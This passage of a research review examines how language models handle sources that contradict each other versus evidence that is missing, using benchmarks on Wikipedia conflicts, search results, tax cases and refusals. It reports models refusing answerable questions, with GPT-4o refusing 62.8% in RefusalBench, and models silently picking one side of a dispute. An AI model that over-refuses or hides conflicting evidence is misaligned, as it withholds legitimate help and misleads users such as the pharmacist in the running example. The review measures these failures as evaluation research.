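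GPT-4o was the exception, with 1,417 and 1,918 yes answers, which is close to balanced. Its many "both" results in the study by Allen and colleagues therefore probably came more from the step-by-step instructions than from a habit of saying yes.

Some contradictory answers may come from trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models have internal components that handle negation correctly, but that later layers tend to use simple shortcuts instead. A model may therefore give inconsistent answers to a claim and its denial even if all the evidence it has learned is on one side.

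Lack of knowledge can also make a model more compliant. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, a model chose among four options, and a simulated user then suggested a fifth. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched to the suggestion 5.5% of the time if its earlier sampled answers had all agreed, and 21.9% of the time if they had varied. The rates were 13.9% and 29.9% on business questions, but hardly differed on medical diagnosis, at 16.6% and 18.1%. User pressure differs from a pair of separate prompts, but if a model with no knowledge of drugs A and B tends to follow whichever prompt it receives, absent evidence will show up as "both". Guo and colleagues attribute varied answers to gaps in the model's knowledge, but they measure entropy, which cannot rule out conflicting evidence as the cause.

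### Disputed claims under "neither"

The opposite error appears in the example that Allen and colleagues use to introduce their method. The model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, so the result was N, which they describe as incomplete knowledge. But they explain the result by saying that people disagree about who discovered America. The model had plenty of relevant information, and the difficulty was a dispute, partly over what "discovered" means. Similarly, the medication reasoner returned N for the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart. The researchers explain that low doses protect the heart in some patients and cause bleeding in others, which is evidence on both sides.

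The cause is probably the high standard set by "verified" and "refuted". A single report is enough to set one of Belnap's marks, but a careful judge will not call a claim verified while good evidence stands against it, or refuted while good evidence supports it. A real conflict therefore fails both tests and is labeled N. Lowering the standard to "some evidence exists", as the step-by-step prompts nearly do, moves conflicts to B but also moves many settled claims there.

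Mixed facts cause a related problem. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 100 scenarios, such as one in which three of five patients improved after taking a drug and two did not. For that scenario, the models judged "the patients improved" and "the patients didn't improve" separately as true, false or neither. Linguists hold that neither sentence is true or false in this case, because each describes the whole group. On average the models answered "neither" to both sentences in 5% of scenarios, and no model did so in more than 15%. Four of the seven most often answered "false" to both. Software that interpreted two rejections as N would report a lack of evidence, although the models had been told every patient's result. These models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

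N can also result from an unclear question. The medication reasoner sent GPT-4o raw labels such as "Nonaddictive(valium)". Allen and colleagues warn that a vaguer label, such as "Monitored(warfarin)", may produce N even if the model has learned the relevant facts.

To find out what the pairs measure, researchers would need claims whose evidence state they already know. For N, these could be claims about an invented drug, and for B, claims with published findings on both sides. The benchmarks that Allen and colleagues used label answers only as right or wrong. Newer models have superseded all six judges, and there appears to be no published replication with models from 2026.

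### Separate scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity

Neutrosophic logic, which Florentin Smarandache proposed in the 1990s, gives each statement separate scores from 0 to 1 for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, which need not add up to 1. In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked four older GPT models for these scores on five statements, with five repetitions per model. They argue that the three scores can separate ignorance from conflict, which ordinary probabilities merge. The average scores for three of the statements test that argument.

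| Statement | Truth | Indeterminacy | Falsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of stars in the universe is even | 0.160 | 0.865 | 0.280 |
| This sentence is false | 0.120 | 0.865 | 0.370 |
| Lying to save an innocent life is right and wrong at the same time | 0.605 | 0.530 | 0.470 |

The new third score averages 0.865 for both the unknowable fact about stars and the paradox, so it does not distinguish them. The truth and falsity scores do distinguish the moral dilemma, because both are fairly high for it. But the dilemma statement, which is about lying, itself asserts a contradiction, so a high truth score may only mean that the models accept it as a description of a dilemma. None of the five statements was a factual claim with contradictory evidence, such as one about the safety of drugs A and B.

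Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's main result is that the three scores added up to more than 1, a condition they call hyper-truth, in 66% of responses. They state that random scores would do this half the time, and conclude that the models favour such states. The correct figure is five-sixths, or 83%, because the triples that add up to 1 or less fill only a sixth of the cube of possible scores. The observed 66% is therefore below the random rate. A replication by Tony Mason with models from five other companies found 84%, almost exactly the random rate. Sums above 1 are also unsurprising because the prompt told the models that a statement can be partly true, partly false and partly indeterminate at once.

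The bilattice of number pairs already represents degrees of conflict and ignorance, with two scores instead of three. *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (2020) extends Belnap and Dunn's logic with probabilities, and *Free Quantification in Four-Valued and Fuzzy Bilattice-Valued Logics* (2023) develops a detailed logic for such pairs. If the pharmacist's chatbot reported such a pair, the numbers would still be stated confidence, so she would need to see the evidence on each side before relying on them.

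## How do models handle sources that disagree?

Suppose the pharmacist now gives the chatbot both the trial and the case reports. The evidence on each side is then in its input, whatever it learned in training. It can report the disagreement, or it can pick a side, with or without mentioning the other. The pharmacist is worst off if the chatbot picks a side and doesn't mention the other, because that answer looks the same as one that every source supports.

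### From swapped names to real contradictions

The first tests gave a model a passage that contradicted what it had learned and recorded whether it followed the passage or its memory. In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues created such conflicts by replacing a name in a passage with another of the same type, a method called entity substitution. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) summarizes two later results. Jian Xie and colleagues found in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) that large models followed coherent outside evidence even when it contradicted what they had learned. Using a 2024 test called ClashEval, Kevin Wu and colleagues found that models did so more readily when their own answer was weak. Xie and colleagues also noticed that three commercial models tended to express uncertainty when given several pieces of conflicting evidence.

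*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on more natural conflicts, using contradictions that Wikipedia editors had flagged. In one, two passages disagree on whether two or three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse. The models saw both passages, and an answer counted as correct only if it reported both claims, noted the contradiction and favoured neither. Only 2% to 10% of answers passed. Most of the rest gave one claim or preferred one of the two. The same models answered correctly 83% to 98% of the time when given a single passage, so misreading doesn't explain most of the failures.

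Telling the models to watch for contradictions helped some of them. Llama 3 70B's score rose from 10% to 44%, but GPT-4's rose only from 6% to 10%. Llama's gain came mostly from explicit contradictions. Its score stayed below 18% when it had to infer the conflict, for example when one passage gave the number of survivors of the *Lusitania* and the other gave the number of people aboard and the number who died. These percentages come from 48 questions, so each answer is worth about 2 percentage points. In *Who's Who* (2024), models similarly did better on questions with more rival answers and tended to miss subtler conflicts.

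### What kind of disagreement is it?

A neutral report suits the monks example, because nothing in the passages shows which figure is right. Other disagreements have a correct answer. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted disagreements by cause and defined how a model should respond to each. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, contains 458 search queries, each with about nine Google results. Two annotators labelled each query independently and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the label.

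A language model then judged whether each answer followed the expected behaviour, and matched human judgement on 89 of 100 examples. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the mode that reasons before answering.

| Type of disagreement | Queries | Expected response | Plain prompt | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | Answer directly, without hedging | 78.4% | 90.1% |
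| Complementary answers that can all be true | 115 | Combine them | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Describe the debate neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the newest answer | 74.2% (with misinformation) | 80.3% (with misinformation) |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source | as above | as above |

The trial and the case reports belong in the third row, where the model did worst. In the failures that the researchers examined, it gave only one viewpoint or leaned heavily towards one. Yet it behaved as expected 88% of the time when the prompt named the type of conflict, and 73% when it had to work out the type first. The model could evidently describe a dispute, but usually didn't unless the prompt drew attention to it.

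Prompting a model to classify the conflict between sources made its answers worse when the sources agreed. The rate of expected behaviour fell from 78% to 75% when the model classified the conflict in a separate step first, and to 71% when it classified and answered in one step. Models usually went wrong by hedging or by offering several answers when one would do.

The 36% figure depends heavily on the judge. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reran the test in October 2026 with the original answer prompt and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time without the reasoning mode. Their judge approved 82.4% of the answers to contested questions. Across all question types it approved 87.9%, compared with the 65.7% Cattan and colleagues had reported for the same model and setting.

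Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is more generous. It agreed with human annotators on 92 of 100 answers, but a judge that approved everything would have done almost as well, because 90% of the answers followed the expected behaviour. In both studies, the judge had no access to the search results, so an answer that presented two viewpoints neutrally and left out a third could pass.

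Giving models the correct type raised scores in both studies, by an average of 24 points in the original and by about 6 or 7 points in the rerun, depending on the judge. The benefit of having a model predict the type is less certain, because it disappeared when the second judge scored the rerun. Models also still often predict the wrong type. The best model in the original study chose correctly for 65% of queries, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 70% in the rerun.

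Khatri and colleagues also took 96 queries on which the sources agreed and rewrote one of the ten results for each to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported some kind of disagreement in 72% of the altered sets and missed the false result in the other 28%. It also raised false alarms in 25% of the unaltered sets.

### Conflicting facts in long texts

People usually ask a model for a fact without asking it to look for contradictions in the material. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2, on material that contained a contradiction. They hid two sentences in collections of real news articles. One named John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of an invented band called Cinderfax, and the other named John Ashwren. The articles were in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and totaled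 between 1,000 and 25,000 words.

Östling and Kurfalı asked who the vocalist was and added "Answer with only the full name." No model gave both names in more than about 1% of queries. But the instruction leaves no room to explain a conflict, so a model that follows it will appear not to have detected one. The researchers therefore repeated part of the test without the instruction.

| Model and length of text | Both names, with the instruction | Both names, without it |
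|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 of 3,000 | 1,113 of 3,000 |
| GPT-5 nano, 1,000 words | 1 of 3,000 | 367 of 3,000 |
| GPT-5 nano, 25,000 words | 0 of 3,000 | 12 of 3,000 |

GPT-5.2 went from almost never giving both names to giving them 37% of the time. The original prompt's format can't explain most of its failures to give both, since it still gave a single name in 63% of queries when the prompt allowed it to say more. Those queries used the shortest texts, and the smaller model's results suggest that longer texts make these failures more common.

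Two features of the test may exaggerate the problem. The researchers set the reasoning models to their lowest effort, and a few of the planted pairs are not strict contradictions (for example, a newspaper can have two editors). Models do better when the prompt tells them to search for inconsistencies, but a pharmacist's question such as "is this combination safe?" doesn't include that instruction. Östling and Kurfalı cite work by Charles Lovering and colleagues in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions when given it.

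### Scoring a report claim by claim

Longer answers are harder to grade because they may handle one dispute well and ignore another. ConflictScore, Liu and colleagues' method, has a language model break an answer into single claims and compare each claim with each source document separately. The model labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. If some documents support a claim and others contradict it, the claim counts as in conflict. Belnap's computer would mark such a claim B.

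The method produces two scores, and lower is better for both:

- CS-C = the number of claims in conflict ÷ the number of claims.
- CS-R = the average over all claims of (contradicting documents ÷ supporting and contradicting documents together).

Suppose a report on drug A makes four claims. The documents agree on three, but the fourth, "A is safe with B", is supported by the trial and contradicted by the case reports. CS-C is 1/4, or 0.25, and CS-R is 0.5/4, or 0.125. If the report instead states that a trial found no harm but some patients bled, each document supports part of the claim. The method counts partial support, so both scores fall to 0.

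Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labelling well in a separate test, detecting 90% of conflicts and correctly clearing 98% of the claims that had none. Liu and colleagues then asked three models for three-paragraph reports on 100 contested topics, using passages that disagreed. These are the average CS-C scores under three prompts:

| Model | Plain request | Brief advice to hedge | Detailed rules on balance |
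|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half the claims in an average report had documents both for and against them. Asking for balance changed the score by less than 0.02 in either direction. This seems inconsistent with the CONFLICTS results, where a better prompt helped a lot.

The scoring may partly explain this. Suppose the report on drug A puts the two findings in separate sentences, "The trial found the combination safe" and "Case reports describe bleeding". The software may mark each sentence as contradicted by the other document. Two of five claims would then be in conflict, raising CS-C to 0.4. The report that includes both findings would score worse than the one that left out the case reports. Liu and colleagues suggest that their detailed rules, which ask for attribution,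 may have had this effect.

ConflictScore also does not account for absent evidence. If every document is irrelevant to a claim, the claim is not counted as conflicting, so it lowers CS-C just as a well-supported claim would. A model could therefore improve its score by adding invented claims that no document addresses.

### What decides which side wins

When a model picks one side, its choice often depends on features that have little to do with which side is true. In the multilingual test, Östling and Kurfalı swapped the languages of the two planted sentences and changed nothing else. If a model chooses by language rather than by the name or its position, its answer should change after the swap. For English and Russian in the longest texts, GPT-5.2 picked the sentence in the same language both times in 86 of 120 comparisons, and in 80 of those the language was English.

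Östling and Kurfalı conclude that language decides fewer than 10% of cases, but they divide by 1,200, the total number of comparisons for all ten pairs of languages. They should divide by 120, the number for each pair (four kinds of question × six ordered pairs of names × five prompt languages). Language therefore matters much more in their data than they report.

Models also respond to the type of source, which is more sensible. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person or thing. The tables differed in one fact, and each was attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But repeating the claim from the weaker source could reverse the preference. Dempster's rule similarly counts a press release as a second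 trial, but the models have no stated rule that an engineer could correct.

Schuster and colleagues also let models answer "Can't be answered", a reasonable choice when two equally plausible tables had no source. Qwen2.5 32B gave this answer a probability of 59%, but most models gave it less than 50%, and the three OLMo-2 models gave it about 1% or less. Choosing it would not have shown whether a model had found two answers or none.

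*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reports that models are consistently biased towards earlier evidence. A single document can also outweigh a well-documented answer. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a research agent running on GPT-5.4 lost 48 percentage points of accuracy after the researchers added one plausible document that directly stated a conflicting answer.

### When to resolve and when to disclose

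Some researchers want a model to settle a conflict, usually by preferring the newer or more credible source. Others want it to present both sides, so they mark answers differently. Asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model reported 258 and added that other sources gave more than 260. Cattan and colleagues marked this as a failure because the lower figure was out of date. Under the WikiContradict standard, a model would lose marks for omitting either figure or preferring one.

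The right response depends on why the sources differ. If a count has changed over time, the model should resolve the disagreement. The answer that Cattan and colleagues approved gave 279 visitors as of March 2024 and labelled the smaller figures as older. The model should also resolve the disagreement when a source is worthless, rather than present both sides. Pham and Tran recall that in 2024 a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, based on a joke in a forum.

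When a disagreement between sources is unresolved, a model should report it. Suppose a pharmacist asks about a drug, and case reports of bleeding conflict with a trial published two years earlier. The later date of the case reports doesn't refute the trial, so a model shouldn't prefer them just because they are newer. The trial's prestige doesn't explain why the patients bled, either. The pharmacist needs both findings, along with the doses and ages that might reconcile them. But if the conflict is between two editions of the same leaflet and the newer one corrects the older, she mainly needs the correction.

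This division is sound but hard to automate, because the system must first identify why the sources disagree. Even the best models in the CONFLICTS tests do so only about 70% of the time. They also make little use of dates. When Khatri and colleagues removed every publication date from the search results, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the models recognize stale pages by wording such as "former" or "as of". They could therefore mistake an old page without such wording for a current one. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that models given explicit cues follow recency more consistently than statements about a source's reliability. A system that can't tell whether the newer source replaces the older one should therefore disclose both. Including an outdated figure only adds a sentence, whereas leaving out the correct one hides the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

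Showing a model the conflicts in its evidence can help it resolve them. Liu and colleagues ran ConflictScore on answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, then showed the models the detected conflicts and asked them to answer again. Accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for a prompt that only asked it to attend to the evidence. The feedback sometimes made answers worse. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages contradicted it.

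Even when a model discloses a contradiction, it may then ignore it. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models misleading documents over several turns of a conversation and then asked for a recommendation. Models that more often acknowledged the contradiction did not give safer advice, and prompts that increased acknowledgement had mixed effects on safety. The measurements are rough, because much of the "acknowledgement" was just the word "however" and the automated judges barely agreed with people. The models were also small and are now old. But human labels supported the main finding, and the pattern is familiar. An answer like "Some patients bled, but you can take both" mentions the case reports but ignores them in its advice.

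### Weighing sources by a prior

Pham and Tran argue that any fixed rule for choosing between sources is a mistake. They consider conflicts between a supplied document and a model's memory, and score a right answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. An answer with probability q of being right then scores 2q − 1 on average, so the model should answer only if q is above 0.5.

Let π be the share of documents that give the right answer in a particular setting. A system that always applies the same rule has the average score

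S(π) = π × (score with right documents) + (1 − π) × (score with wrong documents).

An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B reader scored 55.7 with right documents and −19.1 with wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. If 90% of documents are right, it averages 48.2. If only 10% are right, it averages −11.6, and a system that relied on the model's memory might do better. No fixed rule is best in both settings, so Pham and Tran want the user to supply π as a prior.

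Their system has a component that estimates the probability of each candidate answer, trained on data in which 25% of documents were right. For a new setting, it multiplies the odds of any answer taken from the document by

[π ÷ (1 − π)] ÷ [0.25 ÷ 0.75].

Suppose the document's answer, "safe", starts with a probability of 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3. If π is 0.9, the odds are multiplied by 27 and the probability rises to 0.95, so the system answers "safe". If π is 0.1, the probability falls to 0.18, and the system gives another answer or abstains.

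Pham and Tran also show that measuring the size of a disagreement cannot replace a prior. An earlier method, AdaCAD, gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. When the document was wrong, its average weight was 0.375 if the model had the right answer in memory and 0.367 if it didn't. The weight reflects how large the conflict is but not which side is right, and Dempster and Shafer's K has the same limitation.

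On a benchmark for which the researchers knew the true π, the new system beat the best rival by 45.3 to 29.4 with a Qwen model and by 35.0 to 27.5 with Llama. Its estimates were much less reliable on other benchmarks. On ClashEval, it gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the model had little knowledge, the Qwen version scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reader.

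The argument against fixed rules is convincing for a system that must give one answer to each of many questions, but it is less useful to the pharmacist. She may not know π, and an average over thousands of documents reveals little about one trial. Weighing the trial against the case reports would require a separate reliability for each, much like discounting in Dempster-Shafer theory. Despite the paper's title, the system also picks a winner whenever one candidate passes 0.5. Before choosing, it writes out the document's claims, the model's own knowledge, and whether the two agree, complement each other or conflict, or whether the document has no relevant information. Those notes contain the distinction she needs, but the final step reduces them to an answer or an abstention.

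### Tests without a silent set

Most of these studies don't test how models respond when evidence is missing. Cattan and colleagues dropped the 18 queries for which Google found nothing relevant. Östling and Kurfalı always planted at least one answer, and Hou and colleagues always supplied a relevant passage when they tested how models read documents. These tests therefore can't establish whether a model that answers "the evidence is unclear" when given the trial and the case reports would answer the same way when given leaflets that don't mention the combination. A high score for disclosing conflict might partly reflect a tendency to hedge on any difficult question. CONFLICTS guards against some of this by penalizing hedges when sources agree, but that doesn't test how models respond when sources don't address the question.

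Pham and Tran's benchmark is an exception, since one of its four conditions deletes the fact that answers the question. But its scoring gives every abstention 0 points, whatever the reason.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more informative design that asks the same question under four conditions: with a verified update, with a plausible but false update, with insufficient evidence, and with an instruction to answer according to a counterfactual document. Annotators would record in advance which source should prevail and when the evidence warrants a qualified answer. For the drug combination, researchers could add the trial and the case reports as an unresolved dispute, then grade both the model's answer and the reason it gives for its doubt.

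## Do models mistake contradiction for missing information?

A few studies have tested the same models on both contradictory and missing information. When a model refuses to answer, it often gives missing information as the reason, whatever the real defect is. But when its task is to produce an answer, it usually responds to a contradiction by picking one of the conflicting facts instead of refusing. The pharmacist would then see a plain "safe" or "unsafe" rather than a misleading "no information".

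### Tests that pool the two defects

Early tests that included both missing and contradictory information used school mathematics. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024) lists deleted information and contradiction as separate ways to make a problem unanswerable. In one example of deletion, parents sponsor their daughter's run by the kilometre, but the problem no longer gives the length of the run. *VCSearch* (2024) makes two damaged versions of each problem, one with a number replaced by vague words and one with an added condition that conflicts with the rest. FaithEval, by Yifei Ming and colleagues (2024), made a similar contrast in reading tasks, where some passages lacked the answer and others gave conflicting answers.

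As Tang and colleagues note, most work on flawed problems tests only whether a model rejects the problem or requests clarification. Some definitions put contradictory and missing information in the same category. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, call a question answerable if its context supports exactly one answer, and under-specified if it supports none or more than one. The pharmacist's mixed set supports two answers and her silent set supports none, so both would count as under-specified.

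AbstentionBench tested 20 leading models of its time on 20 datasets, covering six scenarios in which a model should abstain. Models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average, even in fields where such models excel. *Solving versus Verifying*, which cites that result, notes that existing abstention benchmarks mainly test questions with too little information. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles contradictions.

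### Giving the right reason for a refusal

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) required models to name the defect in a question or its passage. They started with 100 questions that leading models could answer correctly from a Wikipedia passage, then used language models to introduce one of six defects into the question or the passage.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks what "the bat" weighs, and the passage mentions a baseball bat and an animal |
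| Contradiction | The passage gives a company's revenue as $10 million and as $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks who runs a company, and the passage covers only its products |
| False premise | The question asks why a "Mars division" failed, and the company never had one |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average salary, and the passage gives two salaries out of fifty |
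| Opinion or prediction | The question asks whether a share is a good investment, and the passage gives only its price |

Each defect came in three strengths. A model should still answer when the defect is mild, such as when official records name Paris as the capital of France and a blog names Lyon. It should refuse at the other two strengths. The first test had 1,600 items, and the researchers made a second one of 1,506 items with ten passages each.

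The prompt defined a refusal code for every defect and ranked the codes in case several applied. "Missing information" ranked last, so a model that followed the instructions would use it only when no other code fitted. But models used it as a catch-all, and it made up 25% of all predictions on the single-passage test. That test has about equal numbers of each defect, so "missing information" is the right code for only one in six of the items that call for refusal. At least a third of the refusals under that code must therefore have been wrong.

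Models can notice a defect in the evidence without identifying it correctly. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it gave the right reason in 54.1% of its justified refusals. It also refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the single-passage test, refusing with the right code on 73.0% of the defective items. Its score fell to 36.1% on the ten-passage test, where the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length improved its refusals by less than one percentage point.

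GPT-4o chose the right code for 98.2% of the items with missing information, but for under 52% of the items in every other category. The 98.2% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that chose the missing-information code for every item would score 100% on those items. A pharmacist who reads "no information on this combination" needs to know how often that message is true, which the 98.2% doesn't measure.

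Muhamed and colleagues single out ambiguity and the wrong level of detail, rather than contradiction, as the defects that models most often reported as missing information. GPT-4o still misnamed many contradictions, and gave the right code for under 52% of them. Even if every question it answered when it should have refused had contained a contradiction, those questions would account for only about 26% of the contradictions, so it must have refused at least another 22% under a wrong code. Its wrong codes were concentrated in "missing information", so it probably mistook contradiction for missing information fairly often.

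Some of the apparent errors come from the labels. One item asks who left a meeting early, and its passage says that either John or Sarah did but that the log doesn't specify which. The expected code is "ambiguous", although the sentence is clear and only the name is missing. Another item asks for the average level of carbon dioxide worldwide and supplies a reading from one street. The expected code is "wrong level of detail", but "missing information" would also be fair. In both cases the evidence state is N, and a pharmacist would take the same next step whichever code she saw. Mislabelling a contradiction is more serious, because she would then take the wrong next step.

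All these results date from June and July 2025, and newer models have superseded the ones in the test.

### Tax cases with a gap or a contradiction

RefusalBench gave models a list of possible defects to look for. In *Solving versus Verifying*, published in September 2026, Albert Sadowski and Jarosław Chudziak tested how models respond when they have a calculation to do. They gave each model 91 short cases about United States income tax, each with the relevant law, the facts and a question. The model had to return an amount in dollars, or "null" if the facts did not determine one.

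In one case, Alice earned $39,212, her husband Bob earned nothing, and the couple file separately. She owes $6,621. One altered version omits the amount she earned and states only that Alice "had income". Another keeps the amount but states both that the couple file separately and that they file jointly. GPT-5 mini returned $6,621 for the original, null for the version without the amount, and $6,621 again for the contradictory one.

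The researchers made 78 cases with a missing number and 108 with a contradiction, and ran each model three times. In the table, "original answer" means an amount within 10% of the correct tax for the unaltered case.

| Model | No answer: fact removed | No answer: contradiction added | Original answer: fact removed | Original answer: contradiction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 64.5% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 74.7% |
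| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27.4% | 14.8% | 0.9% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 76.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.5% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.8% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 43.2% | 0.0% | 7.4% |

Every model withheld its answer more often when a fact was missing than when facts contradicted each other, and for three models the difference was over 60 percentage points. The columns for the original answer, which the researchers rely on, are a weaker comparison. A model that doesn't know Alice's income can calculate the right tax only by luck, so the figure for removed facts would be near zero even for a careless model.

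This matters most for Qwen3.7-Plus, whose abstention rates differ by only about 13 points. It also handled gaps poorly, answering $0 in up to 47% of cases with a missing number. A tax office receiving the $0 would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The last two models need separate treatment because they did badly on the unaltered cases, where GPT-5.2 got 29.7% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 17.9%. Neither reasoned before answering, and the required format left no room for working. Claude abstained on 43.2% of the contradictory cases but only 16.5% of the unaltered ones, so it probably did react to some of the contradictions, although Sadowski and Chudziak attribute its abstentions on them to general uncertainty.

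The design also has a confound, because the removed facts were always numbers, such as an income, and the contradictory facts were always categories, such as filing status. The researchers had good reasons for this, since readers can often infer a missing category from the rest of the story, and two different incomes may look like a correction or a rounded figure. But the results cannot separate the effect of contradiction from the effect of altering a category. The paired problems in *VCSearch* suggest a better design, in which the same fact is missing in one version and contradictory in the other.

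Newer models have superseded at least GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### The same models as checkers

Sadowski and Chudziak then asked each model to label the facts in the same cases as "contradiction", "missing" or "none" (no defect), instead of calculating the tax. The four models that were good at the calculation caught 75% to 83% of the contradictions. When calculating the tax, they had withheld an answer on at most 15% of them. GPT-5 mini also correctly described the conflict in Alice's case.

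| Facts in the case | Labelled "contradiction" | Labelled "missing" | Labelled "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction added | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| Number removed | 0–4.7% | 95–100% | at most 5% |
| Unaltered | 2.5% | 80% | 17.5% |

(The middle row gives the range across models, and the other two combine all six.)

The 16% is probably not the rate at which models mistake a contradiction for missing information, because they also reported missing information in 80% of the unaltered cases (bottom row). There, they usually pointed to a detail that a strict reader could ask for, such as the taxpayer's age or itemised deductions. Excluding the cases they labelled "contradiction", the models chose "missing" for about 82% of the remaining unaltered cases and about 70% of the remaining contradictory ones. Adding a contradiction therefore did not make them more likely to report missing information.

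So these models told contradictory evidence apart from missing evidence fairly well once they had to look for both. But the labels are a poor record of the evidence, because each case could get only one label. A case with contradictory filing statuses and no mention of the taxpayer's age has both defects, and the person preparing the return would want to know about each.

Strict contradictions were the easiest to catch. The four stronger models found 95% to 97% of the conflicts between filing jointly and filing separately, but only 30% to 59% of those between having a child and having no dependents. A child must meet conditions on age, residence and support to count as a dependent, so both statements can be true, and some of these misses were arguably correct readings of the law.

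The researchers turned the check into a safeguard that runs alongside the calculation and replaces the answer with null whenever the label is "contradiction".

| Model | Contradictions with no answer, before | Contradictions with no answer, with the check | Accuracy lost on unaltered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.4 points |
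| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2% | 78.4% | 0 |

This takes one extra call to the model and no training. Running the calculation three times and treating disagreement among the runs as a warning was much less effective, catching only 11% to 35% of the contradictions with more false alarms. The researchers note that four of the six models ran with no deliberate randomness, which leaves little room for disagreement. Even so, methods such as semantic entropy, which depend on varied answers, would probably miss many of these contradictions too.

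The safeguard returns null when it finds a contradiction, but the model also returns null when an income is missing, so the output doesn't show which problem occurred. A developer could easily fix this by returning the label with the null. The client would then know whether to supply a figure or say which of two statements is true.

### Why contradictions get through

Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing income stops the model because a step of the calculation has no input, whereas a contradiction gives that step two usable inputs, so the model can pick one and finish. This explanation fits their results, but they recorded only final answers, so they could not tell whether the models noticed the conflict before answering.

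Tang and colleagues likewise argue that a mathematical problem with conflicting conditions usually has several answers rather than none, which is why they asked models to list them all. On that view, a model can reasonably choose a filing status and calculate the tax, and its error is failing to mention the choice. The tax test made that error hard to avoid because its format allowed only one number or none. With two fields, a model could have reported the tax for each status.

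A test with images and long documents supports and refines the explanation. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) made questions unanswerable in various ways and recorded how often models abstained. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a prompt that warned of consequences for wrong answers, they break down the results by how the questions were made unanswerable.

| Material | What the researchers changed | Cases | Abstained |
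|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents | Hid the evidence | 354 | 86.4% |
| Long documents | Corrupted figures or tables | 196 | 71.4% |
| Long documents | Added a contradiction | 85 | 37.6% |
| Science questions with images | Rewrote the question to need unavailable information | 65 | 78.5% |
| Science questions with images | Made several readings possible | 48 | 45.8% |
| Science questions with images | Masked or cropped part of the image | 80 | 26.2% |

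As in the tax cases, models abstained much more often on documents with absent evidence than on those with contradictions. However, the contradictions included swapped units and currencies, some of which may have made a page wrong without making it visibly inconsistent.

Images were an exception to this pattern. Missing information was the hardest defect there, apparently because models could still guess from the rest of the picture. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when the problem is obvious, as with a blank page, and otherwise try to recover an answer. If so, whether a model abstains depends on whether the input still contains something usable, which contradictory input nearly always does and incomplete input may not.

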